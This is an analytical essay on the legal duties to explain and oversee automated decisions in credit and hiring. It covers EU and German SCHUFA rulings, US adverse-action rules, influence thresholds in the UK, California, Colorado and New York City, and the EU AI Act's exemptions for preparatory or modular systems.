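In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different data about them would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, because few people could use it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed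 information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't replace that weighing with a general rule against access.

This kind of explanation is useful to someone who wants to improve their score, but it can't fully explain why a bank refused them a loan. A bureau could tell an applicant that one fewer missed payment would have raised her score by 40 points, but not whether the bank would then have lent her the money, because only the bank knows its cut-off.

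German courts at first applied the two rulings generously. A regional court in Bamberg found that SCHUFA's scores largely guide lenders' decisions. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) ordered a credit bureau to explain which data had affected a woman's score, how, and with what weight. It held that trade secrecy was no defence, and that people can claim damages if opaque automated processing leaves them feeling powerless.

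Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a narrower view on 21 October 2026. It set aside earlier judgments against SCHUFA and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The Dresden court had required SCHUFA to disclose the weight of its criteria in almost all circumstances, according to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). Under the new ruling, people can generally demand this fuller explanation only once a score has had noticeable consequences for a contract.

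The same ruling makes those consequences much easier to prove. If a company refuses a contract shortly after SCHUFA sends it a score, courts will presume that the score was the cause. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Previously, an applicant had to show how much weight the bank had given the score, without access to the bank's files.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but thinks the court has reduced a right to information to a tool for limiting damage after the fact. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know now what is lowering their score will get only general information, which is a real loss. But the restriction follows fairly naturally from the EU court's test, since no lender can have drawn strongly on a score it has never used. The practical loss may also shrink, because since spring 2026 SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with 12 criteria,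 which it promotes as more transparent, though Hubrig doubts they are as transparent as SCHUFA suggests.

SCHUFA also needs legal permission for any scoring that counts as a decision. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that the existing German provision gave that permission, because it covered only the use of a score and not its calculation. The EU court left that question to them. A new German section on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, and courts have yet to test it.

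The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive set the same date for its own rules to apply. It lets consumers ask the lender for a clear explanation and a human review of the outcome whenever automated processing plays a part in assessing their creditworthiness. The duty falls on the company that refused the loan, and the applicant doesn't need to show that anyone relied heavily on a score. The lender will still depend on the credit bureau for much of the explanation.

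### Reasons from the lender in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that turns down an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender generally has 30 days to do this after it receives a complete application. It must name the principal reasons, such as a short credit history, and these must be factors that it actually considered or scored. It isn't enough to say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or failed the lender's internal standards.

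The lender owes those reasons whether an employee, a bureau's score or a neural network produced the refusal, so calling the score advice does not remove the duty. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a consultancy's note on a 2022 policy statement, adds that the lender remains responsible even if another company supplied the model. If a bureau's data contributed to the refusal, separate rules on consumer reports require the lender to state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA gave OQ much the same answer, which left her no way to get the reasons. The statement does little harm in an American notice because the lender has to give the reasons itself.

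The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned lenders against relying on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when those were not the real reasons. If a model's result was based on someone's shopping habits, for instance, the lender could not just tick "insufficient income". The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

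The withdrawal left the duty in place, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B. An appendix to the regulation already states that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form. But lenders no longer have the clearest official statement that using an opaque model does not excuse them, and the agency that withdrew it may be less eager to enforce the duty.

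A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 narrowed Regulation B's ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule also removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a lender's neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without a legitimate business reason. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over these changes on 29 October. Theirs is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

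The three changes leave the duty to give reasons in place, so it still stands in December 2026. But applicants may be able to do less with the reasons. If a notice reveals that a lender's model penalizes frequent changes of address, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, the applicant would have to show intentional discrimination under the revised regulation. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act.

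### One refusal in two countries

Suppose a 30-year-old woman applies online for a loan of 10,000 euros. The credit bureau gives her a low score, mainly because she has applied for credit five times in three months and has a short credit history. The bank refuses everyone who scores below its cut-off, so it rejects her within a minute.

| Whom she asks | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, after the refusal | A clear explanation of the credit assessment and a review by a person, under the rules the EU directive requires | The principal reasons, such as "too many recent applications for credit" |
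| The credit bureau, after the refusal | How her data produced the score, because the refusal came right after it | Her file and a way to dispute errors, but no reasons for the refusal |
| The credit bureau, before she applies anywhere | Her data and general information about scoring | Her file and a way to dispute errors |

The American applicant doesn't have to work out who made the decision or prove that the score caused it. But she may receive only two short phrases as reasons, with no indication of how much each counted, and the Act gives her no right to have a person reconsider. The German applicant can learn more and contest the result, but she has to ask, and she may have to sue if the bureau disagrees about the score's role. SCHUFA could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the bank refused her because she had no regular income. An American lender would have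 to list that reason whatever part the score played.

### What a bank has to test

A clear explanation can still describe a bad score. An applicant might learn that five recent applications counted against her, but not whether people with that many applications repay less often. The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk partly so that someone tests whether such factors predict repayment. In the United States, banks do much of the testing themselves, under guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because of a model. From 2011, the main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and parallel documents from the other two.

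The regulators now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The word "complex" is new. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules not based on such theory. A credit score is clearly a model. A rule that refuses anyone earning under $20,000 may not be, although that is doubtful if the bank chose the figure by analysing past defaults.

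Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its predictions with what borrowers went on to do. The bank then monitors the model in case it gets worse as customers or the economy change. The reviewers should have enough expertise and independence to criticise the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider testing it again.

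Banks also need to validate the credit scores they buy. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code or data, but they still expect the bank to understand the product's design and performance. It would be poor practice for a large American bank to have no idea how its credit score works.

The guidance is fairly weak, however. The regulators expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The 2026 revision also rescinded more specific material, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

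The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves), which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaced its scoring model with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and recommends whom to refuse, the guidance on validation would no longer apply, even though the refusals could be just as consequential. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the general expectations for managing risk still apply to such tools. The bank would therefore still be supervised, but it would have no agreed account of how to validate such a system.

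A bank that switched to escape validation would be engaging in pathway arbitrage if applicants fared no better. The incentive looks small, because the validation guidance is not binding and the bank would still have to give applicants specific reasons. That duty might be harder to meet, since a language model's stated reason for a refusal may not be the factor that produced it. But banks have other reasons to switch. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects that banks may expand their use of generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions", according to a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

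In April the regulators announced plans for a formal request for information about banks' use of AI. By June they were already questioning banks about it privately, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Later in the year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, including systems that make credit decisions. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, whatever the technology. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

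Under that approach, a language model that refuses loans would deserve close scrutiny, and so would a crude income rule that does not meet the definition of a model. The framework lets examiners judge how much scrutiny each bank needs, and its considerations are only illustrative, so two banks with the same tool could face different demands.

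## How much influence brings an output under the rules

Under an influence test, legal duties apply once an AI output affects a decision strongly enough, whatever the output is called. The EU court's phrase "draws strongly" is such a test for credit scores, and lawmakers and regulators in the UK, California, Colorado and New York City have set their own thresholds for a wider range of decisions. An employer covered by one of these laws can't avoid its legal duties simply by describing a tool's ranking as advice. But someone still has to judge how strongly the output affected the decision, and how often people follow the tool's outputs doesn't show that.

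### Two departments with the same follow rate

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool in two departments, A and B, which each receive 1,000 job applications. In each department, the tool flags 200 applications for refusal. Hiring officers look at the flag and the file, and refuse 190 of the 200, a follow rate of 95%.

Suppose that, without seeing the flags, officers would have refused 184 of the 200 people in department A and 60 of the 200 in department B, all of them among the 190. The tool therefore changed 6 outcomes in A (190 minus 184) and 130 in B (190 minus 60). In A, officers would have refused most of the same people anyway, perhaps because they and the tool both check for a required licence. In B, officers refused most of the 190 because of the flag.

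A tool can also have a lot of influence when its follow rate is low. If officers in a third department refused 100 of the 200 flagged applicants, but would have refused only 10 of those without the tool, the follow rate would be 50% and the tool would have changed 90 outcomes, 15 times as many as in A.

These figures don't show whether the tool did harm. The 130 people in B may lack a qualification that the officers tend to overlook, or the model may be wrong about them. To find out, the employer would have to check the refusals against evidence about who could do the job. The figures also cover only flagged applications, and the tool can influence the other 800 too if officers skim unflagged files.

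An employer can estimate the flag's influence by hiding it on a random sample of applications. The tool still scores those applications, so the employer can compare how often officers refuse flagged applicants with and without seeing the flag. In A, officers would refuse about 92% of flagged applicants with the flag hidden and 95% with it shown. In B, the rates would be 30% and 95%.

A small sample is enough to show that B's tool influences decisions. If the flag were hidden on 20 flagged applications, officers would refuse about six, compared with 19 if they could see it. Reliably detecting A's gap of three percentage points would take roughly 1,000 flagged applications with the flag hidden and as many with it shown, about ten times what A has. A could show fairly easily that its tool has little influence, but not that it has none.

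A hidden sample shows roughly how many outcomes the tool changed, but not whose outcomes they were. To identify those people, officers could record a judgement on each file before seeing the flag, then make the final decision after seeing it. This takes longer, and officers who know the flag is coming may not take much care over their first judgement. Both methods can also understate the tool's influence if long use has taught officers to look for the same things it flags.

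### Human involvement in the UK and California

| Law | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement" | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Duties apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An output used to "materially influence" a consequential decision | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
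| New York City's Local Law 144 | An output used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |

In the UK, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them to a similar degree. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider, among other things, how far it was reached by profiling. The law firm Ropes & Gray says organisations can now make significant automated decisions on almost any lawful basis, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health information. They must tell people about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

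California's regulations define human involvement in more detail. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses an output to make a significant decision without such involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output and how to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that review. A business covered by the rules must give notice before using the tool. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with an exception for some hiring tools.

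If the officers in both departments are trained, read the files and are free to overrule the tool, both departments seem to fall outside California's rules. The 130 changed outcomes in B don't alter this by themselves, because California's test depends on what the reviewer does, not on how much the tool changes outcomes. A business could pass the test with attentive reviewers who nearly always end up agreeing with the tool.

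Department A is probably outside the British rules too. B is harder to classify. The point about profiling is a reason to think the rules cover it, and Ropes & Gray expects that review by someone who routinely defers to a tool will usually not count as meaningful involvement. But B's officers overrule the tool exactly as often as A's, so a regulator with only the logs couldn't tell the departments apart. A blind sample would be strong but not conclusive evidence that B's officers defer to the flag, since an officer may see the flag, go back to the file and be honestly persuaded.

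Employers seem to misjudge their tools' influence in their own favour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers believed they had "decision support" tools when the tools were in practice making fully automated decisions. According to Ropes & Gray, how a company uses a tool day to day matters more than how the maker designed or marketed it. The ICO consulted on draft guidance until the end of May 2026.

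### Colorado's "materially influence"

Colorado's definition comes closest to measuring influence. The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. Under the law, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. The law defines consequential decisions as those about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

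The tool in department B clearly meets this definition. In department A, a strict reading would give rights only to the six people whose outcomes the tool changed, and the employer doesn't know who they are. A broader reading would cover all 190 refusals in each department, because the Act lists recommending as a way to affect an outcome. The text can support either reading, so coverage in A depends largely on how the attorney general interprets it.

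The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two possible standards. Under both, an output such as a score or recommendation is presumed to have material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and it is consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. All 190 refusals in both departments would trigger the presumption, and the employer would then have to rebut it.

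The standards differ in what counts as a rebuttal. Under Standard 1, an output falls outside the rules only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, or if nobody used it. An employer could show, for example, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, which is close to a blind comparison. If officers had recorded such judgements on every file, A could rebut the presumption for 184 refusals and B for 60.

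Under Standard 2, an output falls outside the rules if it was not "a substantial factor", and it may fall outside them if other factors played a significantly larger role. The employer can point to a decision-maker who had the authority and knowledge to decide and who independently reviewed substantial other information consistent with the outcome. A could easily show this. B might too, because an officer who reads a whole file will often find something consistent with refusal. The employer could then have no obligations under the rules to the 130 people whose outcomes the tool changed. Standard 2 is also hard to reconcile with the Act, since a factor can matter much less than others and still be more than trivial.

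In an interim draft on 6 October, the department chose Standard 2 and kept the presumption, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber supports the choice of standard but wants to remove the presumption's trigger. It argues that agreement between a person and a tool doesn't show that the tool caused the result, and that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion should not be covered.

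This objection holds for Department A, where 184 of the 190 refusals would have happened anyway. In Department B, though, most of the agreement does come from the tool. Only the employer can find out which kind of department it has, because a rejected applicant has no logs and can't run a blind sample. It therefore makes sense to require the employer to produce the evidence, provided the evidence can distinguish A from B. Crenshaw would instead base the test on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. That would bring Colorado close to California, whose higher threshold the technology industry group CCIA (2026) had already cited as a comparison in July.

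The draft was still open to comment at a hearing on 26 October. Consumer groups including EPIC urged stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Rules on the meaning of "materially influence" are optional, and without them companies would have only the Act's wording.

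### What Colorado gave up

SB 26-189 replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. The earlier act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, including a factor merely capable of altering the outcome. It would therefore have covered A's tool without any argument about the six people. It also imposed heavier duties. According to Morrison Foerster, the main ones dropped include risk assessment programmes, impact assessments and the duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

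Under the new Act, an employer's main duties are to tell people that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, to explain the decision and the tool's role. People can ask the employer to correct factual errors, but not predictions or scores. They can also ask for a review by a person who considers the primary evidence and doesn't default to the tool's output, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

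Being covered therefore requires much less of an employer than it would have under the 2024 act. This reduces the incentive for pathway arbitrage, but it also means the Act doesn't require anyone to test B's tool before using it.

The explanations may not reveal much about influence either. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a sample notice telling an employee that an automated system was used in a promotion decision and that two people reviewed it. Departments A and B could both send that notice truthfully. But under the same draft, an employer fails to comply if it can't explain how the tool materially influenced the decision, which would be hard for an employer that knows only its follow rate. The law firm Seyfarth notes that either standard could require organisations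 to keep evidence of independent human judgement, which a regulator could at least inspect.

Labels still matter in Colorado. A developer must give its customers documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to materially influence such decisions. As under the EU AI Act, this gives a vendor a reason to state a narrower purpose. The 14-day prediction of nursing care could easily influence a coverage decision, but the Colorado law largely exempts hospitals and health insurers that are subject to federal health privacy law. It also exempts medical devices under FDA oversight.

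The Act may take effect in January before anyone can enforce it. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court in April 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the court then barred the attorney general from enforcing that act or its replacement for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended.

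### New York City's missing audits

New York City has the longest experience with a threshold of this kind. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

The law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

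If the employer's written policy lists the flag as one of five equally important criteria, both departments appear to be outside the law. The policy would be inaccurate for department B, where the flag evidently outweighed the other criteria for many of the 130 people. But the employer is the first to judge whether the law applies, and an applicant who gets no notice may never learn that there was a tool to complain about.

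For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required disclosures from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool.

An employer that hasn't posted an audit may not use such a tool, or may use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that people make the decisions. It may have done an audit and kept it private, it may be breaking the law, or the investigators may have missed the page. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't necessarily mean a violation. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares one group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, and a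 figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department received only two complaints about these tools in that time. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies.

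Both reviews covered the same 32 companies, so the difference in their findings must come from how the reviewers checked them. That difference is good evidence that enforcement was weak, but much weaker evidence of how many employers broke the law. The 17 instances were only potential violations, and confirming them would require establishing how much weight each company gave its tool.

California could face the same problem as New York, because its businesses will also judge for themselves whether their reviewers are involved enough to take a tool outside the rules. Colorado's presumption could avoid some of this uncertainty, because the rules would cover an employer by default when the outcome agreed with the tool. But if the presumption is easy to rebut, companies could do so in their own files and publish nothing, and outsiders would again not know why.

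### What the official knew

English public law offers a different test, which doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977), in which the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places this duty of inquiry within the courts' wider power to review whether public decisions are rational.

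*AI in Local Decision Making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the duty to AI. A council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the system's key inputs came from, or whether they are relevant and of good quality. Because the duty concerns what the official knew, an official who relies on a number needs a reasonable basis for doing so, whether it is labelled a tool's output, an entry in a file or a recommendation.

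Suppose departments A and B belonged to an English council and decided housing applications. An officer in B who had read the file, knew what the tool measured and had seen how often it was wrong could satisfy the *Tameside* duty, even if the flag changed the officer's mind. An officer in either department who refused someone because of a flag they didn't understand might fail it. So a court applying *Tameside* can catch ignorance that an influence test would miss, but it would not object to a strong influence on a well-informed official.

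The duty applies to public bodies but not to ordinary private employers. To enforce it, an applicant has to go to court, usually within three months. Judges leave officials a good deal of discretion over how much to investigate, and generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry was enough.

Influence can still matter when the court decides on a remedy. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, it must normally refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. Blind decisions would be useful evidence of this, although the court would want to know what a properly informed officer would have done, which is not quite the same as what an officer without the tool would have done. About 97% of the people refused in department A would have been refused anyway, compared with about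 32% in B, so the council would find it much harder to argue in B's cases that its failure to inquire made no difference.

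## Preparatory tasks and systems split into parts

The tests in the UK, California and Colorado depend on how people use an AI output, whereas the EU AI Act mostly classifies systems before anyone uses them. A tool sold for filtering job applications is high-risk even if recruiters would have rejected the same applicants without it. But a company can exempt a tool that only does clerical work or prepares for a person's decision, so it has a reason to describe its product as preparatory or split it into parts that each look harmless.

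### What makes a system high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because they belong to products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Companies can claim the exemption only for Annex III systems.

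The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and state how accurate the system is.

A system is on the list if its intended purpose, as the provider presents it, includes one of the listed uses. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. A product is also high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. This would make it harder to use a tactic that the avoision taxonomy predicts, in which a provider sells a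 product for schools as a general-purpose model.

A clear and consistent exclusion still protects the provider, because a customer who uses the system for a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the original company normally has to share documents and technical access with the customer, unless it clearly ruled out a change to high-risk use. An employer could therefore take on the duties without ever having seen the training data.

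Adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change what a system is for, and that human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it can't also exempt a system from those duties. In one of its examples, a background-check tool rates job applicants as low, medium or high risk. People formally review the files, but the rating heavily influences who advances, so the tool is high-risk. A provider may cite the human's role only as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

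The European Commission released the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline had passed. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the deadline was 2 February. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities must use them when they check a provider's classification.

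### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions, on the reasoning that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The examples here follow the Commission's draft.

| What the system is meant to do | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
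| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| Prepare for an assessment | Gives an official the law and guidelines relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

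A provider that meets one condition doesn't have to prove separately that its system is safe, so the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade each pupil applied for is doing a procedural task, because the applicant supplied the category, but it is judging the pupils if it ranks them.

The Commission also reads "improve" narrowly. It notes that legislators deliberately chose this word over "review", and concludes that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A tool that makes a refusal letter clearer could therefore be exempt, but one that changes the refusal to an approval could not, even if the approval was right.

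Software that detects patterns has more freedom, because it is allowed to prompt someone to change a decision. But a person must have finished the original assessment first, and someone must then review the case properly, considering both the earlier evidence and the software's flag.

In most of these pairs, the exempt system handles information and the other evaluates the case. A regulator can usually see that difference in a product's design, without running an experiment. But an exempt system can still influence the decision. If the benefits tool lists the relevant rules but omits an exception that would have helped the claimant, the official may refuse the claim even though the software never evaluated it. The Commission treats such references as general background, which is reasonable for a complete list but much less so for a selective one.

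### Profiling, self-assessment and registration

A provider can't exempt an Annex III system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, nor is scoring the risk that a shipment breaks customs rules. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise be exempt as pattern detection, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

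This rule greatly narrows the exemption in hiring and public benefits, where a score is usually an evaluation of a person. The exemption is mainly useful for software that organises, searches or rewords files.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. Before selling the system, it must write down the intended purpose, the Annex III use involved, the condition it relies on, its reasons for relying on that condition, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. It must show this assessment to a national authority on request and, under Article 49(2), register itself and the system in an EU database. Neither the provider nor its customers then have any of the high-risk duties for that system.

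A provider that concludes its product was never on the Annex III list has neither of these tasks. The Commission puts a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements outside the list. It treats a tool that schedules interviews as on the list but exempt, so only the scheduler's provider has to register. A provider with a doubtful case might therefore prefer to argue that its product is off the list, since this leaves no entry in the database for anyone to question.

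### A hiring product in four modules

In the draft's one-paragraph section "Protection against circumvention", the European Commission says authorities can evaluate a misclassified system, order the provider to comply or take corrective action, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to get around the rules. The Commission addresses splitting systems into parts in an earlier section on complex systems.

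There, AI systems that form part of a larger system count as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A part that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The Commission makes an exception for procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case.

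A company might sell recruitment software in four modules. The first extracts qualifications and work history from CVs, the second scores each applicant from 0 to 100, the third sorts the applications by score, and the fourth drafts rejection emails.

| Module | By itself | Connected to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts CV data | Exempt | High-risk, because it feeds the score |
| Scores applicants | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles them | High-risk |
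| Sorts by score | Possibly not AI at all | High-risk, as part of the ranking |
| Drafts rejections | Probably exempt if a recruiter has already decided | Depends on what triggers the draft |

The draft guidelines treat as exempt a system almost the same as the extraction module, software that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, and either condition might fit.

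The extraction module does not qualify for the exception once it is connected to the scorer, because its output affects the score. Suppose it doesn't recognise a foreign nursing qualification. A recruiter who reads the CV would see the qualification, but the scoring module receives an empty field and gives the nurse 35 instead of 80. The exception is unavailable even if the extraction module is easy to separate from the scorer or was built by another company.

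The sorting module can't do anything useful without the scores. Under the Act, an AI system has to infer how to generate its outputs. Putting numbers in order by a fixed rule probably involves no inference, so the module by itself might be ordinary software that the Act does not cover. But in the combined product, it determines whose application a busy recruiter reads first, and the Commission would assess it as part of that product.

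The rejection module is the hardest to classify. The Commission exempts a tool that sends personalised emails acknowledging applications, and a module that sends out a recruiter's decision seems similar. If the recruiter decides first, and the module would work equally well with any other hiring product, it looks separable. But if the software drafts a rejection for everyone who scores below 50 and the recruiter only presses "send", each draft is in effect a recommendation to reject. The module then contributes to the decision and should be assessed with the scorer.

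A company could easily make its modules look separate, for instance by giving each one its own brand, contract and server. The requirement that a part not feed the assessment is much harder to get around. To keep the extraction module exempt, the company would have to stop the scorer from using the module's data, and the scorer would then need another way to read CVs.

The rule is less clear if the parts come from different companies, for example if an employer buys the extraction module from one provider and the scorer from another, then connects them itself. Even if both providers classify their own products honestly, it's uncertain who would be responsible for the combined system. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided in such cases. If the scorer's provider builds the extraction module into its own product, it needs a written agreement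 with the module's supplier covering the information and technical access required to comply. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty.

An employer could ask a general-purpose agent to read 200 CVs, pick ten people to interview and write to the rest. The agent would perform all four functions even though nobody had sold it for hiring. Because the Commission's rule on agents requires an intended high-risk purpose, the classification would depend on how the provider described and marketed the agent. If the provider had consistently excluded hiring, the duties would probably fall on the employer because it changed the agent's purpose.

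### Misclassified systems

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* requires a national market surveillance authority to evaluate an exempted system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to bring it into compliance and take corrective action, and it may set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. A provider that misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements faces a fine for the misclassification itself.

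The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, when a provider breaches its high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, and in 2026 the European Union extended this concession to companies somewhat above the usual size limit. A provider that gives an authority misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

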